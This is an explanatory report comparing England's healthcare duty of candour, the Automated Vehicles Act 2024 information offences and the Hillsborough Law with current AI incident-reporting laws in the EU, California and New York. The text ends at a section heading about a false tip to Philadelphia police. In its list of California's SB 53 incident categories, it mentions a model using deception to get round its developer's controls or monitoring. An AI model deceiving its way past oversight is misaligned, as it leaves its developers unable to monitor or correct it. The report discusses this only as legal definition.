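# The UK statutory duty of candour as a model for AI incident disclosure

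## Where the healthcare duty came from and how it works

A duty of candour is an obligation to be open about what has gone wrong. In England, the statutory duty of candour requires hospitals, care homes, GP surgeries and other providers of care to tell patients when an incident during their care has harmed them beyond a set threshold, to explain what happened and to apologise. The provider owes this duty to the person harmed. Other duties, some of which share the name, concern what an organisation tells its regulator, and an injured person may never learn what was reported. The 2024 offences for self-driving companies are one example. Similarly, a hospital could report a drug error to a national database but conceal it from the patient.

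Like a hospital, a company that builds or runs an AI system usually knows far more about a failure than the person harmed, and has reasons to keep quiet. People concerned with AI therefore look to the healthcare duty, which has also been in force long enough to provide more than a decade of practice on which harms count, who must disclose them and what they must say.

### Origins

A judge raised the idea of a duty of candour before Parliament did. In 1985 and 1987 Lord Donaldson, who as Master of the Rolls headed the civil side of the Court of Appeal, suggested that if doctors must answer a patient's questions before treatment, they should have to answer them afterwards too. His remarks did not bind other courts, and he described himself as "flying a kite".

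The case that defeated the idea of a common-law duty of candour concerned Robbie Powell, a ten-year-old boy in south Wales. The European Court of Human Rights set out the facts as his parents gave them in *Powell v. the United Kingdom* (2000). In December 1989 a hospital paediatrician suspected Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands that can be fatal but is treatable if diagnosed in time. He wrote to the family's general practitioners that Robbie needed a test to confirm it. Nobody carried out the test or told the parents of the suspicion. When Robbie fell ill again the following April, his parents sought help seven times from five doctors. He died on 17 April 1990.

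Within days the parents saw a summary sheet in their son's notes, with a typed entry on the back that Addison's disease was being considered. The back was blank in the copy the health authority sent them that November. A typist from the practice later told an appeal hearing that, after the boy's death, she had followed instructions to destroy a referral letter and type a backdated replacement.

The health authority admitted liability for the failure to diagnose and paid £80,000 plus costs. The parents also sued the general practitioners over what they had done after the death, and the doctors asked the High Court to strike that claim out. Mr Justice Butterfield did so in 1996, even though a judge deciding such an application must assume that everything the claimant alleges is true. He held that once a patient has died, information for the parents has no bearing on treatment, and so "there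 is no legal obligation" to provide it. The Court of Appeal agreed in 1997, reasoning that the doctors had owed their duty to the child and not to his parents. According to the European Court of Human Rights decision, English law therefore gave doctors no duty to tell the parents of a child who had died through their negligence the truth about the death, or even to refrain from falsifying the records. This applied to civil claims; forgery and perverting the course of justice remained crimes. The Strasbourg judges rejected the parents' application, mainly because they had settled the negligence claim, and did not decide whether a right to the truth exists.

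No prosecution followed either. According to the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) accepted in 2003 that there was evidence of negligence, forgery or perversion of the course of justice against various doctors, but decided that too much time had passed and that the police had in effect given them immunity. The head of the CPS apologised in late 2024 to Robbie's father, who is still campaigning for a duty of candour on every individual public sector worker.

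The gap in the law stayed open until the scandal at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, where many patients suffered appalling care between January 2005 and March 2009. Robert Francis QC chaired the public inquiry and published his report, known as the Francis Report, in February 2013. He found in the health service "an institutional instinct which, under pressure, will prefer concealment". The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, repeats the passage in its guidance for providers, *Regulation 20*. The charity Action against Medical Accidents had pointed out in 2011 that providers had to report a wide range of incidents to a national body or to the CQC but had no statutory duty to tell the patient.

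Francis wanted the law to require candour towards both patients and authorities. Under his proposals, providers who believed or suspected that their care had caused death or serious injury would have to tell the patient, whether or not the patient asked. Doctors, nurses and other registered professionals would have to report such suspicions to their employer. Giving the information would not in itself count as an admission of liability, and patients would have a remedy if their provider broke the duty. Directors would have to be truthful with regulators. Francis also proposed criminal offences for individuals who knowingly obstructed disclosure, misled a patient about an incident or lied to a regulator.

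The government replied in November 2013. It accepted 204 of his 290 recommendations in full, 57 in principle and 20 in part, and rejected nine, according to HFMA's *Government response to Francis report*, a summary for health service finance staff. It adopted the duty of candour and made the CQC responsible for enforcing it, but applied the duty only to organisations. Individuals would answer to their professional regulators instead, as one of those regulators, the Health and Care Professions Council, noted in HCPC's *Government response to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013). Ministers rejected the proposed offences of obstructing disclosure and misleading patients. They proposed a separate offence for care providers that supply false or misleading data when giving authorities information they are owed. Directors would be liable if they consented to the offence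 or let it happen through neglect. The regulation that followed provides no remedy for patients, though one had been proposed.

Francis had asked for a duty covering death and serious injury. The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, then asked Norman Williams, President of the Royal College of Surgeons, and David Dalton, a hospital chief executive, to advise on the threshold. The Royal College of Surgeons' *Building a culture of candour* describes their review. The final duty, which took effect for NHS trusts in 2014 and for all other providers in 2015, also covers moderate harm.

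### The statutory and the professional duty

*The conflict between the safe space and duty of candour* (Beaumont, 2026) describes two duties to be open after an error, a statutory duty that binds healthcare providers and a professional duty that binds the regulated professionals who work for them. The professional duty is older. Before the Francis Report, the General Medical Council already required doctors to apologise and explain promptly when a patient had suffered harm, and the Nursing and Midwifery Council had a similar rule for nurses.

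The two duties also have different enforcers. A doctor who hides an error answers to the General Medical Council, while the CQC deals with the provider and does not judge the performance of individual staff. The hospital must also do more than have an honest conversation with the patient. For the incidents that Regulation 20 specifies, the CQC warns that carrying out the professional duty alone is not enough, because the statute also prescribes a procedure.

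### When the duty applies

The CQC's *Regulation 20* page has the full nine-paragraph text of the duty. Paragraph (1) requires registered persons to "act in an open and transparent way with relevant persons" about the care and treatment they provide. A registered person is the provider or its registered manager. In an NHS trust, which needs no registered manager, the trust's leaders are responsible. This general duty has no harm threshold or set procedure, and it applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

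The relevant person is the patient or service user. If that person has died, is under 16 and not competent to decide about the matter, or is 16 or over and lacks mental capacity, it is whoever lawfully acts on their behalf. An English provider today would therefore owe candour to parents in the Powells' position.

The regulation's remaining paragraphs deal with notifiable safety incidents. An event is a notifiable safety incident if it was unintended or unexpected, it occurred while the provider was carrying out an activity that the CQC regulates, and, in the reasonable opinion of a healthcare professional, it has caused or might cause harm above the threshold for that type of provider.

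Most of the difficulty lies in the words "unintended or unexpected". In June 2022 the CQC revised its guidance to clarify that they describe the care, not its result, and the current version, *Notifiable safety incidents*, keeps that reading. If treatment went as intended and expected, the incident may fall outside the definition even if the patient was harmed. The guidance's worked examples include one incident that meets the definition and one that does not.

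In one example, a prescribing error on a mental health ward led staff to give a detained patient double her normal dose of lithium for several days. She developed lithium toxicity, needed admission as an inpatient and recovered fully. The incident qualifies because the overdose was unintended, happened during a regulated activity (the treatment of people detained under the Mental Health Act 1983) and caused moderate harm. The harm was moderate because it was significant but not permanent and required a moderate increase in treatment. The trust must therefore carry out every step in the regulation.

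In the other case, an elderly woman had a coronary artery bypass. The operation went to plan, but she had a large stroke during it and died soon afterwards. Surgery is a regulated activity and death is the most serious harm on the list, but the case doesn't qualify as a notifiable safety incident because nothing unintended or unexpected happened in the treatment itself. Her family can rely on the general duty of openness in paragraph (1), while the lithium patient, who recovered, is entitled to a formal account, an apology and a written follow-up.

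A known complication can still fall within the definition. The professionals involved must judge in each case whether something in the care departed from what they intended or expected, even if the patient consented to the procedure and its risks. The organisation that may have to disclose an incident therefore makes the initial judgement. That judgement must be reasonable, and the CQC may follow up incidents that a provider did not mark as triggering the duty if the description and level of harm suggest that it should have.

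The definition does not depend on fault. The CQC gives the example of a child with an unknown latex allergy who went into severe anaphylaxis when a dentist examined them in latex gloves. Nobody had made a mistake, but the incident still qualifies. The example also shows that it can be hard to separate care from its result. The dentist did the check-up as intended, and the CQC counts the allergic reaction as the unexpected event, though one could as easily call it the outcome.

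The threshold of harm depends on who provided the care. Paragraph (8) covers health service bodies, which for this purpose means NHS trusts and NHS foundation trusts. Paragraph (9) covers all other providers, including private hospitals, dentists and care homes.

| | NHS trusts, paragraph (8) | Other providers, paragraph (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | The incident could result in the harm, or appears to have done so | The incident appears to have resulted in the harm, or the patient needs treatment to prevent death or an injury that would lead to such harm |
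| Death | Yes, if it relates directly to the incident and not to the natural course of the illness | Yes, on the same condition |
| Other harm | Severe harm, moderate harm, or psychological harm lasting at least 28 days | Impaired senses, movement or intellect for at least 28 days; changes to the structure of the body; pain or psychological harm lasting at least 28 days; shortened life expectancy |

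Severe harm means a permanent loss of bodily or mental function, such as brain damage or the removal of the wrong limb. Moderate harm requires both significant but not permanent harm and a moderate increase in treatment, such as an unplanned readmission or extra time in hospital. An unplanned return to the operating theatre is therefore not enough by itself.

An incident can meet the threshold in one kind of provider and miss it in another. Prolonged pain, for instance, is a separate category only under paragraph (9); in an NHS trust it would have to amount to one of the harms in paragraph (8). The CQC says the thresholds differ because the government aligned each one with a system that providers already used to report incidents to authorities, to reduce the burden on them. Trusts used the national incident database, while other providers notified the CQC of deaths and serious injuries.

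Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, fall outside the notification procedure. The CQC reads the phrase "could result in" in paragraph (8) as covering harm that may appear later, so the phrase does not bring near misses in. Action against Medical Accidents had argued that patients should usually be told about near misses. Francis called the arguments powerful but rejected them because he thought the news would often confuse and distress patients to no discernible benefit. He wanted staff to keep reporting near misses within the health service so that others could learn from them. *A question of candour*, from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, records that Don Berwick, who reviewed patient safety for the government in 2013, also opposed an automatic duty to tell patients about every error, including near misses. The exclusion follows from the purpose of the duty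 to patients, which is to let people understand what has happened to them. An authority that wants to prevent future accidents has a stronger claim than a patient to be told about near misses.

### What the provider must do

A provider must act "as soon as reasonably practicable" after becoming aware of a notifiable safety incident. The regulation sets no deadline in days. Because the duty begins when the provider becomes aware of the incident, it also applies to incidents first discovered in a later review of old cases or a large recall of patients. Providers are not legally required to follow the procedure for incidents that predate the regulation, but the CQC still expects them to apologise and be open about whatever has come to light.

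A representative of the provider must give the news in person. At that meeting the provider has to:

- give an account of all the facts it knows about the incident at that date, true to the best of its knowledge;
- say what further enquiries it believes are appropriate;
- apologise.

The provider must then send a written notification that repeats the account given in the first conversation, gives details of the enquiries and their results, and apologises again. It has to disclose what it knows at the outset, without waiting for its investigation to finish, and report back later.

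The provider must give the relevant person reasonable support throughout. The CQC's examples include an interpreter, an advocate, directions to mental health services and contact details for independent organisations. The provider must also keep a secure written record of the meeting and copies of its correspondence. If the relevant person cannot be contacted or declines to speak to the provider, the notification steps no longer apply, but the provider must record its attempts to contact them. The CQC still expects the provider to report the incident through the usual notification system and to investigate it, to prevent the same harm to others.

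The regulation defines an apology as "an expression of sorrow or regret in respect of a notifiable safety incident". A provider can therefore apologise before it knows the cause, and must do so even where nobody was at fault. The CQC stresses that an apology is not an admission of liability. It cites NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, as saying that an apology will not affect a provider's indemnity cover. In 2007 NHS Resolution's predecessor gave a weaker assurance, telling trusts only that expressions of regret "would not normally constitute an admission of liability", and Francis thought that such caution encouraged staff to hold back.

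An apology is easier to protect than the factual account. A patient may learn from the account that she has grounds to sue, which worries a cautious organisation more than apologising does. Francis had recommended that the statute itself should stop providing information from counting, on its own, as evidence or an admission of liability, but Regulation 20 has no such clause.

### Incidents at another provider

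Patients move between providers, so the one that discovers an error is often not the one that made it. A hospital may find, for example, that a GP surgery missed a fracture weeks earlier. According to the CQC, the hospital must then inform the surgery and be open with the patient about whatever it has found. The surgery, not the hospital, must carry out the notification procedure because the incident happened there.

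The patient should therefore hear something from whoever is treating them, without waiting for the earlier provider to act. The earlier provider, which has the records and the staff who were there, gives the full account, but only if it accepts that the incident meets the definition. Where several providers contributed to the harm, they should investigate together, and each remains responsible for meeting its own duty.

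If a provider breaks the duty, the CQC can issue warning or requirement notices, impose conditions on the provider's registration, or prosecute. It can go straight to criminal enforcement, but prosecutions have been rare.

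## Candour towards regulators and inquiries in the Automated Vehicles Act and the Hillsborough Law

Hospitals owe the duty in Regulation 20 to patients, whereas the offences in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* concern self-driving companies that withhold information from the government, which decides whether their vehicles may drive themselves on the road. The offences originate in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reforms. *Automated Vehicles* called the obligation behind the offences a duty of candour. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would create another duty of candour, which public authorities and officials would owe to inquiries and inquests.

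### Why the Law Commissions wanted new offences

The Law Commissions planned for two kinds of regulated company. The authorised self-driving entity is legally responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, and the no-user-in-charge operator oversees journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. Each would submit a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that its vehicles or operations are safe. Much of that evidence would come from the company's own tests, on technology it understands better than the regulator. The Commissions concluded that "any lack of candour" would undermine the whole process.

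The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission also had to decide what should replace the offences that apply to human drivers. Their Consultation Paper 3, published in December 2020, reports that courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving between 2009 and 2018. Those offences need a human driver, so they do not apply when a vehicle drives itself. The Commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture" instead of transferring the offences to the company. The regulator would find out what had gone wrong and have it fixed, and a company that had complied honestly would not face prosecution merely because a human driver would have. Such a system depends on honest information, so they proposed making it a crime to deceive the regulator.

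The consultation paper lists the conduct the Commissions feared. A company might skip required tests, misreport or suppress bad results, or obtain confidential test scenarios and train its system only to pass them. It might also install a "defeat device", software that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did to evade emissions standards. The Commissions reviewed eight existing offences and found that four applied only if somebody had died. Several were hard to prove against a large company, because English law usually requires prosecutors to show that a senior figure who counts as the company's "directing mind" took part in the crime. Health and safety law was a better fit, but prosecutors rarely used it for road traffic, and its two-year maximum sentence seemed light compared with the penalties for drivers.

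Of the 73 respondents who answered the main question about the proposals, 49 agreed, 23 answered "other" and one disagreed. Industry was less enthusiastic. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders accepted that offences might be needed but wanted them kept for "extreme behaviour only", and the developer Oxbotica thought criminal sanctions "not practicable" for automated vehicles. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *Automated Vehicles* (2021), objected to using drivers' offences as a starting point, because human drivers have their own motives, impairments and attitudes to risk.

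The most substantial objection was that the proposals allowed a conviction without proof that anyone had meant to deceive. In their analysis of the responses, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission quote Mobileye, a developer of automated driving technology, as saying this would create "extreme legal exposure". Mobileye wanted prosecutors to have to prove dishonesty or serious wrongdoing. The Commissions replied that it is often difficult to prove what a company "knows", so they preferred to require the company to show that it had taken care.

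### Whether the duty came from healthcare

The two chapters in which the Commissions developed their duty suggest that they drew it from sources other than the NHS duty, despite the shared name. Chapter 11 of the 2022 report uses the phrase "duty of candour" but does not cite Regulation 20. Chapter 14 of the consultation paper, which contains the original proposals, mentions neither the phrase nor the regulation.

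The main model was regulation 95 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which makes it a crime to withhold information about a medicine's safety, quality or efficacy from the medicines regulator, or to give the regulator false information. The Commissions adopted its approach of punishing silence as well as lies, and its defence for companies that took proper care. The regulation governs what a manufacturer tells the regulator and gives patients no right to be told anything.

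The Commissions also drew on aviation, nuclear and health and safety law for examples of how to hold senior managers liable, and on the Insurance Act 2015 for a definition of senior management. They considered adapting another rule from that Act, which requires a business to present its risks to an insurer in a reasonably clear and accessible way. Most consultees wanted a similar rule for safety cases, to stop companies hiding a crucial test in thousands of pages. The Commissions decided that a badly organised safety case should not be a crime, because a court would judge it with hindsight, and that the regulator could send it back instead.

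The healthcare duty and the automated vehicle offences therefore have separate origins, and experience with one is weak evidence about the other. The models that the Commissions followed also provide little evidence. The Commissions found little information on how the medicines offence works in practice, and none of the four prosecutions that the nuclear regulator had brought by 2020 concerned false or misleading information.

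### What the Act makes a crime

Parliament adopted most of the scheme in sections 24 to 27 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. In the table, "company" covers authorised self-driving entities and no-user-in-charge operators, including those still applying for approval. An information notice is a formal demand by the Secretary of State for information.

| Provision | Who commits the offence | Conduct | Defence | Maximum prison term |
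|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 24(1) | The company | Gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety | Due diligence | 5 years |
| Section 24(3) | The company | Fails to provide safety information that a regulatory requirement or an information notice demands | Due diligence | 5 years |
| Section 24(4) | Anyone | Destroys, alters or suppresses such information, intending to prevent accurate disclosure | None specified | 5 years |
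| Section 25 | Anyone guilty under section 24 | The offence concealed a heightened risk of a kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone | The offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |
| Section 26 | The individual nominated as responsible for the information | The company commits a section 24 offence | The individual's own due diligence | As for the company's offence |
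| Section 27 | A senior manager | Consents to or connives in the company's section 24 offence | None specified | As for the company's offence |

Courts can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both, but a company can only be fined. The maximum prison sentence of five years is well above the two-year maximum for the medicines, aviation and nuclear offences that the Commissions had studied.

Information is relevant to safety if it "would affect a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying it thought a test result was unimportant. During the consultation, several firms complained that "safety-relevant information" was too vague a basis for a crime. The Commissions answered that any list in the statute would soon be out of date, and that regulators should publish guidance on what they expect to receive.

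Prosecutors must prove that the company's information was false or misleading in a relevant way, but not that the company knew it was. The company then has a due diligence defence if it proves that it took every reasonable precaution and all proper care to prevent the offence. A company with good records of how it checked its data could escape conviction for an honest mistake, or for an engineer's lie that its checks could not reasonably have caught. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders and Mills & Reeve had asked for the softer rule in medicines law, under which the company need only raise some evidence of its precautions and the prosecution must then disprove them. The Commissions refused because only the company knows what precautions it took.

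The offence of failing to provide information is narrower than the one the Commissions recommended. They wanted it to be a crime for a company seeking authorisation to leave out anything relevant to safety. Section 24(3) applies only to information that the company was required to provide, so its reach depends on what ministers put in regulations and what officials ask for. The offence of deliberate suppression, by contrast, has no equivalent in the Commissions' recommendations. They had decided against a new offence for junior staff, partly because fraud law already covered most deliberate wrongdoing. But under section 24(4), a junior engineer who deletes required test data to keep it from the regulator commits a crime.

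### Suppressed night-time tests

The Commissions used an example to explain when a death should bring a heavier penalty. A company runs two night tests, one involving a cyclist and one a pedestrian, and both show a problem with the vehicle's sensors. The company suppresses the results. One of its vehicles later hits a tree at night, and the people inside die.

Prosecutors would first have to establish an offence under section 24 of the Act. If regulations required the company to submit all its test results, leaving these two out would be enough. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to show that its submission was misleading, perhaps because it described the sensors as reliable in all lighting. The missing results would easily meet the test of relevance, because a reasonable observer who saw them would think the vehicle less safe.

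To prove the section 25 offence, prosecutors would also have to show that the missing results would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that the crash was of that kind and caused the deaths. The outcome would then depend on how broadly the court defined the kind of incident. If the court defined it as hitting cyclists and pedestrians, hitting a tree would not count. The Commissions intended a wider reading, in which the two tests point to a general problem with driving at night. They did not want the offence to cover a death in daylight, even if the regulator, had it seen the results, would have refused to authorise the vehicle and so kept it off the road.

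The company could still avoid conviction under section 25 by proving that its earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk when the crash happened, for instance because it had since replaced the sensors. The accused therefore bears part of the burden of proof on causation. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, had argued for something similar because the ground between a false statement and a death years later is "so broad and so murky".

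Five AI, a developer, objected to any heavier penalty for a death. It thought a company that hid a grave danger but was lucky deserved more blame than one that hid a minor danger and was unlucky. The Commissions accepted that the outcome may be a matter of chance, but thought the public would expect the charge to reflect a death. They wanted the victim to be "central to the proceedings". The bereaved family would still depend on those proceedings to learn what the company had hidden, because sections 24 to 27 do not require the company to tell them about the night-time tests.

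### Who answers for the company

Regulations may require each company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an offence under section 24, the individual commits it too unless they prove their own due diligence. The company's defence does not protect the individual, so a court could acquit a company that had sound systems and convict the individual who had ignored them. HORIBA MIRA, an automotive engineering firm, had warned that anyone who signed a safety case would run an excessive personal risk, because nobody could be expected to have understood all of it.

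Other senior managers are liable only if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. The Commissions first proposed to include neglect, but developers pointed out that a finance director may know nothing about vehicle safety while a technical lead with no managerial title knows a great deal. Section 27 therefore covers anyone with a significant role in decisions about the company as a whole or about the activities the information concerns. Because sections 26 and 27 treat these individuals as having committed the section 24 offence themselves, the individuals also appear to face the fourteen-year maximum under section 25.

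None of these provisions was in force at the end of May 2026, two years after the Act became law. Section 14, which allows ministers to make rules on sharing information, was not in force either.

### Whether companies must volunteer what they learn

A safety case can be accurate when a company submits it and wrong a year later, after a software update or an unexpected pattern of crashes. Two law firms, Burges Salmon and BLM, therefore suggested a continuing duty to tell the regulator about new safety information. Mobileye accepted that companies should pass on new information, but worried that regulators would use it to condemn earlier statements made in good faith.

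The Law Commissions rejected a continuing duty because they thought it would overburden companies and send the regulator information in no useful order. They also thought it would be hard to say when a suspicion that earlier information was wrong had "crystallised into knowledge that should be disclosed". They preferred that the regulator question companies at set intervals, with false answers being an offence. Some questions would be specific and others general, such as whether the company knew of any other safety concerns with its vehicles.

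Periodic questions set a clear time when the company must answer and give prosecutors a clear statement to test. But a company that discovers a serious fault a week after answering could lawfully say nothing until the next request, unless another rule required it to report. Regulation 20, by contrast, requires hospitals to act as soon as reasonably practicable after becoming aware of an incident. Hospitals must also decide when they know enough, but they start with an injured patient, whereas a vehicle company may have only an odd pattern in its data.

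The Commissions were more willing to require reports of particular events. In the consultation paper they provisionally proposed requiring licensed operators to report accidents and "untoward events", as defined by the regulator. Seventy-one per cent of respondents had supported an earlier version for passenger services, which covered near misses. Bus and coach operators already have a similar duty to report failures or damage that could have caused injury.

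Under section 14 of the Act, the rules for authorised companies and licensed operators may require them to collect information and share it with the Secretary of State, other public authorities or private businesses such as insurers. Ministers could use this power to require companies to report new safety concerns as they arise. Breaking such a rule could be a crime, because section 24(3) covers any failure to provide safety information under a regulatory requirement. The Commissions' objections would not prevent ministers from making the rule, but they would be reasons to draft it carefully, with defined events and deadlines. Section 14 does not mention people injured in a crash as recipients, although its list is not exhaustive.

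Under the Act, prosecutors generally cannot use a person's response to a government information notice as evidence against that person in a criminal trial. The main exception is a trial for one of the Act's own information offences. If a company admitted in its response that a vehicle's sensors were faulty, prosecutors could not use the admission against it in a manslaughter case, but they could use it in a trial for an information offence to prove that the company had earlier concealed the fault. The protection does not cover claims for compensation.

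### The Hillsborough Law

The Hillsborough Law grew out of a crush at a football stadium in Sheffield on 15 April 1989 that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters. Andy Burnham introduced the first version of the law as a backbench bill, which fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2017 election. The government introduced the present Bill in September 2025.

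The duty would fall on public authorities and on individual public officials, whereas Regulation 20 binds only the provider. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), authorities and officials must first notify an inquiry or investigation if they think that their actions may be relevant or that they hold relevant information, and must then provide whatever information and assistance it directs them in writing to give. They owe this duty to public inquiries, including non-statutory ones set up by ministers, and to coroners, who investigate unexplained and unnatural deaths. Ministers could extend the duty to other investigations by regulation.

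The first stage is a duty to volunteer information, which the Law Commissions had thought too burdensome for vehicle companies. The duty is easier to apply in an inquiry, which has a defined subject, so an official can judge what is relevant to it. Because the duty relies on that defined subject, it has little effect where nobody has opened an investigation.

Failing to comply with the duty would be a crime. The Bill would also make it an offence for an authority or official to mislead the public, intentionally or recklessly, if they know or ought to know that their conduct is seriously improper. Two further offences, for seriously improper acts and for breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury, would replace the common-law offence of misconduct in public office. Bereaved families would get legal aid without a means test at inquests where a public authority is an interested person.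 This would help them question what the authority discloses, although the authority would owe the duty to the coroner.

The duty partly covers private companies. Clause 4 extends it to "other persons with relevant public responsibilities", and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Holding power to account* (2025), took the Bill, as introduced, to cover businesses that act on behalf of public bodies. A company that runs an AI system for a government department might therefore have to assist an inquiry into that system's failures. Selling an AI product to the public does not in itself count as acting on behalf of a public body.

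The Bill stalled mainly over the intelligence services. The government postponed its remaining Commons stages in January 2026, and in May a parliamentary motion, *Hillsborough Law* (2026), called for the duty to cover the intelligence and security services. By July ministers had agreed to this, with a "secure process" for disclosing information that could affect national security (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The Commons passed the Bill unanimously on 14 July.

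Campaigners still want the Bill strengthened. On its page *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, the law reform charity JUSTICE asks Parliament to make chief executives fully accountable for compliance and to change the offence of misleading the public so that it no longer requires proof of actual harm. That requirement might let officials escape conviction if their lie was exposed before it did any damage. PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) argues instead that the Bill has had too little scrutiny.

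According to *The Hillsborough Bill* (Alton, 2026), the House of Lords gave the Bill its second reading, the debate on its general principles, on 1 September 2026. JUSTICE lists a briefing dated December 2026 for the Lords report stage. After that stage, the Bill still needs a third reading, the Commons' agreement to any Lords amendments, and Royal Assent.

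## What AI developers must disclose now, tested on two incidents of 2026

Neither Regulation 20 nor the Automated Vehicles Act applies to AI developers in general. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do require the companies that build the most powerful models to report serious incidents to an authority, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these three laws requires developers to tell the people affected by an incident.

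### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

The AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The American laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train models using an amount of computation above a very high threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they bring the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

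| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | As for Article 55 | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Close to California's definition |
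| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority | The state Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days at most, with shorter limits for deaths and the gravest disruption | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
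| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Originally from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Notice to people affected | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

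"Without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 adds specific deadlines. Signatories must make a first report within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

California's definition is narrower than the EU's. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

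- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

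According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping control. If a chatbot gave one user fatal advice, the incident might therefore fall outside the definition. In an NHS hospital, one patient's unplanned readmission can trigger the duty of candour.

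The report can be much less detailed than the account an English hospital owes its patient. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor but may redact what companies call trade secrets, as the news site CalMatters (2025) reported. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have.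 The attorney general will enforce New York's law, and injured people will have no right to sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general duty to report AI incidents. An organisation's disclosure duties depend on where it used the system and what went wrong. Suppose an NHS trust uses AI software to read scans and the software misses a tumour. If the error meets the definition of a notifiable safety incident, Regulation 20 requires the trust to give the patient an account and an apology. The software company has no such duty to the patient, though as the manufacturer of a medical device it may have to report the failure to the medicines and devices regulator.

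Data protection law comes closer to a general duty of candour. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must normally notify the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. It must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. These duties apply whether or not AI caused the breach, but many AI failures, such as bad medical advice or a wrongful refusal of benefits, involve no breach of personal data.

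In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no such bill by November 2025. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, which would create an AI authority, had its first reading in the House of Lords in March 2025.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for incident reporting in 2024. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane argued that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lacked an up-to-date picture of AI failures and risked learning about new kinds of harm from the news. He cited more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. He wanted the department to set up reporting for the government's own use of AI in public services, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot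 database.

These reports would go to government. The proposal's summary says that reports of incidents in public services could "possibly" also go to the public, for accountability, but does not propose telling the individuals harmed. If a faulty algorithm cut off someone's benefits, the incident could appear in the database without that person learning why.

A written parliamentary question on 18 November 2025 used the phrase "duty of candour" in connection with AI. It asked the department what assessment ministers had made of a duty on AI developers and deployers to disclose publicly any biases they found in their algorithms or training data. It compared this with disclosure in "regulated sectors such as medicines", which was also the Law Commissions' main model for the automated vehicle offences. Such a duty would require developers and deployers to tell the public about a defect in a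 product, but not necessarily to tell a rejected job applicant that the defect had affected her.

The minister's reply, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not take up the idea. It cited existing data protection, competition, equality and sectoral rules, a government-backed competition for ways of tackling bias, and the AI Security Institute, which had by then tested more than 30 models. The institute's tests can find dangers before an incident, but they give nobody a right to an explanation afterwards.

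### The false tip to Philadelphia police

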